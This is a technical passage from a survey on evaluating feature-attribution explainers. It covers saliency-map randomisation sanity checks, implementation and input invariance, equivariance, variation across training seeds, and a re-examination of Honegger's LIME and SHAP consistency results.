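An explainer that estimates the Shapley values by sampling will usually pass where the exact calculation fails. Suppose it averages over 25 random orders for each input. The estimates for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0.5) coincide only if x2 gets the credit for the product equally often in both runs, and the probability of that is

C(50, 25)/2^50 ≈ 0.11

So the sampled explanations differ 89% of the time, and the duplicate check counts each difference as a success. With 10,000 orders, the pass rate rises to 99.4%. Two runs on the same input, (1, 1, 1), would differ just as often, so the inputs don't cause the differences. An explainer that returned random numbers with many decimal places would pass almost every time.

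The constant explainer can pass the strict axiom even without noise if its output changes from (3, 2, 1) to (3 + x1/10^6, 2 + x2/10^6, 1 + x3/10^6). Every input then has its own explanation, the explainer is still perfectly repeatable, and its Lipschitz estimate is one millionth. The strict axiom therefore excludes some correct explanations but allows one that is useless in practice.

### Limiting how often explanations coincide

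Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start from a requirement that ignores small differences between inputs: if two cases are far apart, their explanations must be more than a set distance apart. They then soften it, because different cases may sometimes "credibly receive the same explanation". The softer version, which is one part of a larger set of criteria, limits only how often this happens:

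P( d(E(f, x), E(f, x′)) < Δ, given that d(x, x′) > ε ) < λ

Schuster and Boge measure the distance between cases on the inputs together with the model's outputs, and leave the thresholds Δ, ε and λ to the context. For simplicity, the calculation here uses only the inputs. Each feature of the example function takes the value 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 inputs and 297 pairs of inputs more than 1 apart. The exact Shapley values are identical for 21 of these pairs, or 7%, and differ by at least 0.7 for the rest. With Δ = 0.1 and λ = 10%, exact Shapley values therefore pass. The constant explainer and the version with the tiny additions both fail, at 100%.

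But the Shapley values would have failed with a limit of 5%, and the example gives no reason to prefer 10%. Schuster and Boge partly allow for this by letting λ vary between regions where shared explanations are more or less plausible. Noisy explainers also still have an advantage. If an explainer draws three random scores between 0 and 1 for every input, two of its explanations are within 0.1 of each other only about 0.4% of the time, which is much better than the exact Shapley values do.

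### Explanations that ignore the model

An explainer can give different explanations for different inputs without using the model at all. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture, gives a different result for almost every picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, which are attributions that give each pixel of an image a score. A viewer might well accept the outline of a bird as the reason a network recognised a bird. To rule out explainers that ignore the model, the explanation also has to change when the model does.

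Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. Its cascading form starts at the output layer and works down to the input, randomising one more layer at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Another form randomises only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by rank correlation and by measures of visual similarity, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch.

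The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only have memorised these labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If an explainer produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the maps cannot depend on the relationship between images and labels.

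Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation, did not change either. In the shuffled-label test, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

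With Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, the bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The example function shows how the two correlations can differ. If randomisation turned it into −2·x1 − x2·x3, the Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) would go from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (−2, −0.5, −0.5), which reverses the signed ranking but leaves the absolute scores unchanged.

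The choice between signed and absolute scores had already caused a dispute. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the workshop paper that preceded these tests, reported that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) and argued for signed scores, with which Integrated Gradients passes. But a heat map of absolute values hardly changes, so the method still fails for someone who sees only that map.

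Part of the resemblance comes from the input itself. A method that multiplies by the input gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible however the weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. If black is the baseline, the zero scores are correct, because a pixel equal to its baseline value contributes nothing.

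### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. An untrained network may already respond to the digit, and a trained network should, so a good explainer could highlight it for both.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Here that object was the espresso, so the trained network should rely on it alone, whereas an untrained network should not favor either half. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one, and plain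 gradients did the same. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to separate most methods. Their evidence consists largely of example maps judged by eye, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues warned against, but Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct answer because they had built the task.

A more damaging objection is that the test favors noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of unrelated random scores gets close to the best possible result on SSIM, because the index depends on the covariance of the two maps, which is zero for independent noise. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods. The duplicate check, which tests the input instead of the model, has the same flaw. On a different test, which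 blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Binder and colleagues also argue that part of a faithful explanation should survive randomisation. For example, a network's lower layer might compute x1 and x2·x3, which the top layer combines as 2·x1 + x2·x3. Randomising the top layer changes the output to a·x1 + b·x2·x3, which has Shapley values (a, b/2, b/2) at (1, 1, 1). The values for x2 and x3 are equal whatever a and b are. An explainer that gave them different values would look more sensitive to the model but would be wrong.

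In real networks, the parts of an image that strongly activate the lower layers still tend to dominate after randomisation. Suppose ten units are ten times as active as ten others, and random weights give the strong group a positive total. Binder and colleagues derive a formula under which the weak group's total exceeds the strong group's only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so its explanations should have been similar too.

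They accept the original premise that changing the model should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect, but cannot rank the explainers that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing models, so that noise in the maps affects the comparison less. It also randomises from the input layer upwards, which destroys the features that the top-down order preserves. The gradient methods scored worse, as expected from the noise objection, but the overall gap between methods narrowed only modestly. On one network, the largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

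The "efficient" version drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and calculates how much the entropy ξ of the explanation rises, meaning how evenly the scores are spread over the bins of a histogram:

(ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

If the entropy goes from 2 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. An edge detector gets exactly 0, and random scores get about 0, so noise alone no longer gets a high result. This version adds the assumption that a random network should have a more disorderly explanation than a trained one. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 finding.

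Hedström and colleagues then checked whether the tests' results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of data, network and explainers, at least one revision was more reliable than the original. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650, and having two revisions gave two chances to beat the original. No version exceeded 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the efficient version sometimes ranked GradCAM or SmoothGrad below random scores, though by small margins.

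All ten explainers changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test, including Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. Schuster and Boge read the 2018 experiments as evidence that most saliency maps fail to distinguish different models. That claim goes beyond the 2018 results, in which gradients and GradCAM passed, and the later results weaken it further.

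Variants continue to appear, including one in DFKI's catalogue that leaves the weights unchanged and inserts random activations at a chosen layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original procedure to a new image classifier, finds little similarity after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Random scores would also have produced low similarity, so the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

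### One image, two classes

An image classifier computes a score for every class, and an explainer can be applied to any of these scores. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with one saliency map for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the first might take it as good evidence that the network had recognised a husky, but the second would then be equally good evidence that it had recognised a flute.

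Schuster and Boge count this as a failure to give different cases different explanations. It does not violate Honegger's axiom, because there is only one input. It also does not prove that the maps are inaccurate. If a model has two classes and one class's score is the negative of the other's, the same pixels determine both scores, and maps of absolute values must be identical. Rudin objects that a map showing which part of the image the network uses leaves out how the network uses it.

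The husky is a single example. Rudin doesn't count how often such pairs occur, but expects them to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. Rudin also criticises publishing maps only for the correct class, because readers then can't tell when the maps for all classes are identical. Users can check this by requesting maps for several classes, including plainly wrong ones.

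## Changes that leave the model's behaviour the same

In the randomisation tests, researchers change what a model computes and expect its explanations to change too. They can also change something that does not affect the model's behaviour and expect the explanations to stay the same. For example, they can write the same function in another way, shift the scale of the data and correct for it inside the model, or move the object within the frame when the classifier ignores position. Separately trained models of equal accuracy are a harder case, because they may behave alike on the test data and still be different functions.

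### Two programs for one function

Implementation invariance requires two models with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for it because an attribution divides the credit for an output among the features, a task defined without reference to the network's internals. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different starting points can produce the same function with different parameter values, and the attributions should not depend on which values training happened to reach.

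One program computes the product in the example function as x2·x3, and another computes it as (x2 + 1)·x3 − x3, which is equal for all values. An explainer that only queries outputs receives the same numbers from both, so the exact Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) and LIME's scores with σ = 1 are (2, 0.73, 0.73) for both programs. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME meets the requirement for this reason, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad as meeting it too. If the explainer uses random sampling, a fair comparison has to use the same seed for both programs.

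Gradients also pass. In the roundabout program, the output changes with x3 at a rate of (x2 + 1) − 1 = x2, the same as in the direct program. The chain rule guarantees this in general, because multiplying the slopes of the individual steps gives the slope of the whole function.

Methods that pass credit back layer by layer under rules of their own have no such guarantee. One simple rule splits the change in any product evenly between its two factors. In the direct program, the product rises from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. In the roundabout program, (x2 + 1)·x3 rises from 0 to 2, so x2 and x3 each get 1. The subtraction then takes 1 away from x3's credit, and the attribution is (2, 1, 0).

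DeepLIFT and Layerwise Relevance Propagation (LRP) use less crude rules, but they fail as well. DeepLIFT replaces each slope with a ratio of finite changes: how far a unit's output has moved from its value at the baseline, divided by how far its input has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks built from the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU on x1. Inside, they differ whenever x1 is below 1, but then both output 0. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and the scores are:

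| Network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In the upper network, the last unit's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything it passes back through that unit. In the lower network, the last unit's input starts at 0, so DeepLIFT passes everything back in full. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which does not generally hold for finite changes. The ratios of output change to input change multiply correctly along a single chain of units, but errors arise where several features feed into one unit, with non-linear steps both before and after they combine.

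Not every version of SHAP meets the requirement. The 2018 form of Tree SHAP handles an absent feature by following both branches of any split on it and weighting each branch by its share of the training rows. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if x2 and x3 are both 1. Of its 100 training rows, 40 have both features at 1, 40 have both at 0, 10 have only x2 at 1, and 10 have only x3 at 1. A tree that tests x2 first and a tree that tests x3 first can give identical outputs. For a case with both features at 1, the tree that starts with x2 gives x2 a score of 0.45 and x3 a score of 0.15. The other tree gives the reverse, and both sets of scores are repeatable. Filling in absent features from the 100 rows and querying the model's output instead gives each feature a score of 0.3 for both trees.

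Sundararajan and colleagues combine implementation invariance with three other axioms: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, a feature the function ignores gets a score of zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the individual functions' scores. Only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths, satisfy all four. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline both qualify.

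### Shifting the data

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further requirement, "input invariance", and tested it with a small construction. A unit in a network's first layer computes w·x + b, where w are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Now add the same vector m to every input and replace the bias with b − w·m:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

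The shift cancels, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before, and the adjusted network gives the same output for x + m as the original network gave for x. The two networks are still different functions, since they agree only if each gets data in its own encoding, so this is not strictly a case of implementation invariance.

In the example, subtracting 1 from every feature turns the input (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0). The adjusted model is 2·(x1 + 1) + (x2 + 1)·(x3 + 1), and its output is still 3.

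| Explainer | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on pixels between 0 and 1, then made a second network by adjusting the biases for pixels between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The two networks' maps were identical for plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, which estimates from the data which input patterns activate a unit. The maps differed for gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with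 the method whose maps it averaged.

They add that the methods that passed would fail on networks with identical predictions but different weights. This may be true of Guided Backpropagation, but it cannot be true of plain gradients, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the baseline. In the original encoding, a baseline of zeros is a black image. After the shift, black is −1 and zero is white, so attributions from the same baseline measure how the digit differs from a white page. The attributions before and after the shift therefore measure different things, as do those from the two baselines that Sarpong and Commey compared. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value shifted from 0 to −1 with the images, so the baseline stayed black and Integrated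 Gradients passed.

It failed again when the shift was a checkered pattern, because the shift then varied from pixel to pixel while the baseline remained uniform. The example function behaves the same way. If all features lie between 0 and 1 and the shift adds 1 to x2 only, the lowest value in the data is still 0, but a baseline of zeros now corresponds to x2 = −1 in the original encoding. The attribution therefore changes from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (2, 1, 0).

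Integrated Gradients uses only gradients and the difference between the input and the baseline. If the user shifts the baseline by the same vector as the data, its scores stay the same. If the scores do change after a constant shift, the fault therefore lies in the rule for choosing the baseline rather than in the integration. DFKI's catalogue counts any change in the explanation after such a shift as unwanted sensitivity. This is fair for gradient times input, but with Integrated Gradients, a tester should first check that the baseline still represents the same thing.

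A careless choice can do real damage, however. To show how much, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and computed a shift that would make it appear in the explanation of a digit. For gradient times input, the shift that produces a desired attribution ŝ is

m = ŝ / (gradient at x) − x

with the division done feature by feature. In the example, someone who wants the attribution (0, 3, 0) at (1, 1, 1) needs the shift (−1, 2, −1). The shifted input is (0, 3, 0), and multiplying it by the gradients (2, 1, 1) gives the desired scores, although x1 accounts for two thirds of the output. With the real digits, they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat still showed up in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

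Only PatternAttribution, a relative of PatternNet, was unaffected by all the shifts tested. It derives its reference point from how the inputs vary together with a unit's output, and adding a constant does not change that variation. Normalising the data before computing the explanation would also have countered these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it would not counter other transformations. They also point out that, although a cat in a picture is easy to notice, nobody could rely on spotting the problem by eye with audio or text.

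### Moving and rearranging the input

Some models treat whole families of inputs alike. A classifier of heartbeat recordings may give the same answer wherever in the cycle the recording begins, and a model of molecules may ignore the order in which a file lists the atoms. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, ask what explanations should do in such cases. Let G be a set of reversible transformations, such as all the shifts in time, and write g·x for the input x after transformation g. The model is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. An explanation e can respond correctly in either of two ways:

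- **Invariance:** e(g·x) = e(x). A list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction should stay the same when the recording starts later.
- **Equivariance:** e(g·x) = g·e(x). A map of the important moments should move with the recording.

Neither usually holds exactly, so Crabbé and van der Schaar average a similarity over all transformations in G:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g of sim(e(g·x), e(x))

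Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g of sim(e(g·x), g·e(x))

For numerical scores, "sim" is the cosine similarity from the repeatability tests. For categories, it is the share of matching entries. A value of 1 means the explanation meets the requirement at x.

The example function has one such symmetry, since swapping x2 and x3 leaves the output unchanged. At (1, 2, 1), where f gives 4, the Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) are (2, 1, 1) both before and after the swap, as equivariance requires. With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), they are (2, 0.5, 1.5) before the swap and (2, 0, 2) after it. Equivariance requires (2, 1.5, 0.5) after the swap, and the cosine similarity between the actual and required values is 0.69. The equivariance score is higher, at 0.85, because G includes the transformation that changes nothing, which contributes a 1 and raises the average considerably in a group this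 small.

The asymmetric baseline causes the failure. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, in general, attribution methods based on gradients or on perturbed inputs are equivariant if the transformations only rearrange the parts of the input and leave the baseline unchanged. Shifts leave a uniformly grey image unchanged, but they alter a photograph. Methods that rank training examples by the model's loss are always invariant. Methods that use the model's internal representation, including those that detect human concepts in it, are invariant only if that representation is.

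The experiments matched the proofs. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested between 433 and 1,000 examples each of heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews and images of clothing, using a model built to be exactly invariant for each type of data. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which both use random baselines, were not equivariant. When an image of a T-shirt was moved, the model gave exactly the same probability, but the Gradient SHAP map visibly changed. Some of this change would probably occur without moving the image, since every run draws new baselines. Concept detectors were invariant when applied to the model's invariant layers, but not when applied to its equivariant layers.

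For explanations that ought to be invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a repair that works with any method. It explains every transformed version of the input and averages the results:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g of e(g·x)

Starting from a transformed input only changes the order of the terms in the average, so the result is the same. On the heartbeat and clothing data, the invariance of concept explanations rose steadily with the number of sampled transformations and became perfect once the average included all of them. The clothing images have 100 shifts, so perfect invariance requires computing 100 explanations instead of one. For some methods, a partial average was nearly as good, and users can stop sampling when the invariance score is high enough.

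An attribution has to be equivariant, so this formula would be wrong. Averaging heat maps over all shifts of an image would spread the scores evenly over the picture, so each map first has to be shifted back to the original position. In the example with the baseline (0, 1, 0), the scores for the swapped input are (2, 0, 2), which become (2, 2, 0) after swapping back. Averaging them with (2, 0.5, 1.5) gives (2, 1.25, 0.75), and the same procedure on the swapped input gives (2, 0.75, 1.25), as equivariance requires. Here the repair is equivalent to averaging over the baselines (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which is another sign that the baseline was the problem.

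Real image classifiers are often only approximately invariant, and their explanations can be much less so. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network during training and found that its predictions remained almost invariant to rotations and reflections while the equivariance of its gradients collapsed. They conclude that an explainer's good results on exactly invariant models do not carry over to nearly invariant ones.

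As with sharp changes between neighbouring inputs, the explainer is not necessarily the cause. If 0.01·sin(100·x2) is added to the example function, swapping x2 and x3 can change the output by at most 0.02, but the gradient for x2 can change by as much as 1. Averaging this change away would hide a small but real asymmetry in the model, so Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend the repair only if the model itself is invariant.

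### When models are equally accurate but separately trained

Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal outputs. Suppose x2 and x3 are the same measurement recorded in two columns, so they are equal in every row of the data. Three models then make identical predictions on all of it, although they are different functions:

| Model | Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) | Output at (1, 1, 0) | Output at (1, 0, 1) |
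|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + x2·x3 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| 2·x1 + x2² | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| 2·x1 + x3² | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 |

Implementation invariance does not apply here, because the models give different outputs on inputs that are not in the data. Each attribution correctly describes its own model.

Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured the effect in cancer research, where scientists often read a classifier's most important genes as a biological finding. The method, EvoXplain, trains a model many times under settings a practitioner could reasonably choose and compares the explanations. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The patients were divided into training and test sets in 100 ways, and each division was used with 100 strengths of the penalty on large coefficients. The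 models averaged 98.4% accuracy, and the accuracy of strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points.

Their top genes differed far more. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never among those of the weakly penalised models. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones. Randomness in the explainer or in training cannot explain this, because SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, and such a regression has only one best fit for given data and a given penalty.

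Researchers often deal with such disagreement by averaging. Bensmail simulated practitioners who try a range of penalties, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. The reported list shared 41 genes with its closest single model. However, the position of the range largely determined which model was closest (rank correlation 0.92 over 350 simulated practitioners). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports based on a conventional range.

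Averaging did worse in a reconstruction of a published workflow, refitted on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 reported genes, and none of the 50 ranked in the top 50 of every refit. The refits still disagreed when compared on the same patients. But when Bensmail varied only the seed of a boosted tree ensemble, the explanations clustered around a single explanation.

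### Language models with different training seeds

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the training seed. The seed determined the order of the training texts, the starting values of the newly added layers and which units dropout switched off. They kept 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all 100 put in the same class. They then scored each word with LRP, which is deterministic.

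For one text of about 50 words, the seven most important words were listed for each model. All 100 lists together contained just 10 different words when training had adjusted only the final classification layers, but most of the words in the text when training had adjusted the whole network.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what affects how much explanations vary with training randomness. They trained 200 models per task and measured how strongly each model's explanation correlates with the average explanation of the others. In one artificial task, the models had to identify whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James". All the models were perfectly accurate, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, attributing nearly all of the prediction to the name. Shuffling the other words lowered the agreement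 slightly.

Replacing "James" with a random word had a larger effect. The models were still perfectly accurate, but they had to recognise one class by the absence of "John", and LRP can only score words that are present. For that class, the correlation dropped to about 0.7. On real texts, agreement also differed between tasks. The models sorted astrophysics from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy and news from opinion with about 96%. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the first task depends more on distinctive vocabulary.

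A correlation of 0.7 with the average explanation may overstate how much the models agree. Suppose half the models give all the credit to one word of a ten-word sentence and half give it all to another. Each explanation still has a correlation of about 0.67 with the average, although models from different halves credit different words. This example is more extreme than the data of Loncour and colleagues, who describe a flatter pattern with somewhat higher scores at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

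LRP is not implementation invariant, so it could in principle give different explanations for two training runs that arrive at the same function. These experiments therefore cannot show how much of the variation comes from models that reason differently and how much from LRP. Repeating them with an explainer that depends only on the models' outputs would help to separate the two.

Seeds also matter outside language models. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers, a type of image model, under identical settings with three seeds. In one configuration, each of the three models showed a different pattern, which the paper labels aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed report in *Agree to Disagree* that explanations of medical models with the same architecture are also volatile when the training changes.

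### Should their explanations match?

Several frameworks for judging explanations require them to stay similar across separately trained models. Dembinsky and colleagues count Nauta and colleagues among those who ask for similar explanations from different models trained on the same data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes this requirement in its Explanation Reliability Index, which gives a low score to explanations that drift between training runs. The paper argues that hospitals and energy companies update their models regularly and may use explanations to monitor them over time, so if the explanations fluctuate with every update, an important change will be hard to notice.

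Dembinsky and colleagues leave the demand out of their framework. They reject the assumption that different models must follow the same reasoning, since there are often several valid reasons for the same event (the Rashomon effect). Kelly and Chockler (2025) provide some support in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. For three image classifiers, they looked for small sets of pixels that are enough on their own to produce the original class, and for sets whose removal changes it. The patterns differed between the classifiers. They found these sets by querying each classifier on masked images, without looking inside it, so the differences do not depend on how the networks were built.

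The reply is convincing when the explanation is meant to describe a model. If a lender's classifier relies on x2, an explanation that names x2 is correct, even if an equally accurate classifier would have relied on x3. The reply is less convincing when readers take the explanation as a fact about the world. A biologist who reads that HMGCS2 distinguishes tumours from normal tissue wants to know about tumours, and a gene that drops out of the model under another reasonable penalty is weak evidence about them. For such readers, Bensmail describes a method from Laberge and colleagues that reports only the statements about importance on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. For the three models with the duplicated measurement, the method would report that x1 matters most but would not rank x2 against x3.

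The rejected applicant's case falls in between. The explanation should describe the model that made the decision, but the lender had no accuracy-based reason to choose that model over another. Bogaert and colleagues argue that developers should at least measure how much the training seed affects explanations, because in the extreme case any one explanation would be completely arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which every training run uses the same list of concepts, definition of a concept's absence and method of adding up contributions. This makes explanations from different runs comparable, but the runs can still score the same concept differently.

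Dembinsky and colleagues go further than their conclusion needs when they cite evidence that two models with the same outward behaviour can work in radically different ways inside. If the models agree only on ordinary data, this is the Rashomon effect again. If they agree on every possible input, implementation invariance requires identical attributions, however different the insides are. The argument conflicts with this requirement because explanations have two uses. An engineer who wants to remove redundant units from a network needs to know how it computes its output, so the direct and roundabout programs for x2·x3 should get different explanations. An applicant who wants to know which entries affected the score needs to know only the function the model computes.

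Anyone who can query the models can check whether a difference in their attributions is justified. The three models with the duplicated measurement give different outputs from one another at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so their different scores for x2 and x3 reflect a real difference in behaviour. If their outputs had matched on every input where x2 and x3 differ, the difference in scores could only have come from the explainer.

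## Testing one explainer against several requirements

An explainer that always returns the same scores passes any test of repeatability or neighbourhood consistency, and one that returns random scores usually passes a test of separability, so an explainer needs to be tested on all three. Honegger ran these tests on LIME and SHAP in 2018, under the names identity (repeatability), stability (neighbourhood consistency) and separability.

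### Three tests on two data sets

Honegger used two data sets. The first has the sale prices of more than 21,000 homes around Seattle, with 16 features per home. The second has a year of hourly readings from 100 machines, with 19 features, and the model has to predict which of four components fails, if any. Honegger trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees on each data set, and also a small neural network on the machine data. Tree SHAP could explain the tree models, but the neural network required Kernel SHAP, which took more than five minutes per explanation. The neural network's test therefore covered a sample of only 5,456 readings, and still took over two weeks on three virtual machines.

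The identity test explains the same input repeatedly and checks whether the explanation changes. The separability test looks for identical explanations of different inputs.

The stability test for house prices compares two lists for every house. One list has the distances from that house to all the others, and the other has the distances from its explanation to theirs. The house passes if Spearman's ρ between the lists is above zero. The same calculation for the input (1, 1, 1) of the example function, with exact Shapley values and three other inputs, looks like this:

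| Other input | Distance from (1, 1, 1) | Its Shapley values | Distance from (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 1.12 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 2 | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.41 |

The nearest input has only the second-nearest explanation, so ρ is 0.5 and (1, 1, 1) passes. Honegger also uses the predicted price to calculate distances between houses, but the table leaves it out.

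For machine failures, the stability test sorts the explanations into five clusters, one for each predicted class. It uses k-means, with each cluster's centre starting at the average explanation for its class. The algorithm assigns every explanation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the explanations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. An explanation fails the test if it ends up in another class's cluster.

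These are the pass rates as Honegger printed them:

| Data and model | Explanations | Test | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, trees | 5,355 | Identity | 0% | 100% |
| | | Separability | 99.9995% | 99.9999% |
| | | Stability | 99.93% | 100% |
| Machine failures, trees | 218,115 | Identity | 0% | 100% |
| | | Separability | 88.7% | 99.9% |
| | | Stability | 99.92% | 99.85% |
| Machine failures, neural network | 5,456 | Identity | 0% | 100% |
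| | | Separability | 100% | 100% |
| | | Stability | 99.5% | 99.96% |

Honegger concluded that SHAP's explanations are more consistent than LIME's, and therefore easier to interpret and more accurate, in line with a user study by Lundberg and Lee. It is doubtful that consistency implies accuracy, since an explainer that gave the same scores for every input would be perfectly consistent. Honegger also acknowledged that the experiments covered only two explainers and two data sets and involved no human participants.

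### What the percentages count

The two separability scores for LIME on tree models, 99.9995% and 88.7%, are on different scales. For the houses, Honegger counted pairs. There are 28,670,670 pairs (5,355 × 5,354) if each is counted in both directions, and 134 of them had identical explanations. The machine score is based instead on the number of explanations that had a duplicate, 22,163 out of 218,115. At most 134 house explanations (2.5%) had a duplicate, so the house score would be at least 97.5% on the machines' scale. LIME still did worse on the machine data, but by less than the difference between the printed scores.

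The 88.7% is also slightly wrong. If 22,163 of 218,115 explanations fail, 89.8% pass. The printed figure comes from dividing the failures by the number of passes instead of the total. The other percentages below 100% in the machine results contain the same error, but those results have so few failures that it barely changes them.

It is more puzzling that LIME produced any duplicates. Its 0% score on identity should mean that it never gave the same input the same explanation twice, yet more than 22,000 of its explanations matched that of a different input. Honegger suggests that duplicates become more common as the number of explanations grows, because the small sample for the neural network had none.

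Sample size alone is unlikely to account for this. The sample was a fortieth of the full set, so any given pair of duplicates had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being in it. The full set had at least 11,000 such pairs, so about seven should have turned up. None did, which suggests that the switch from trees to a neural network mattered too.

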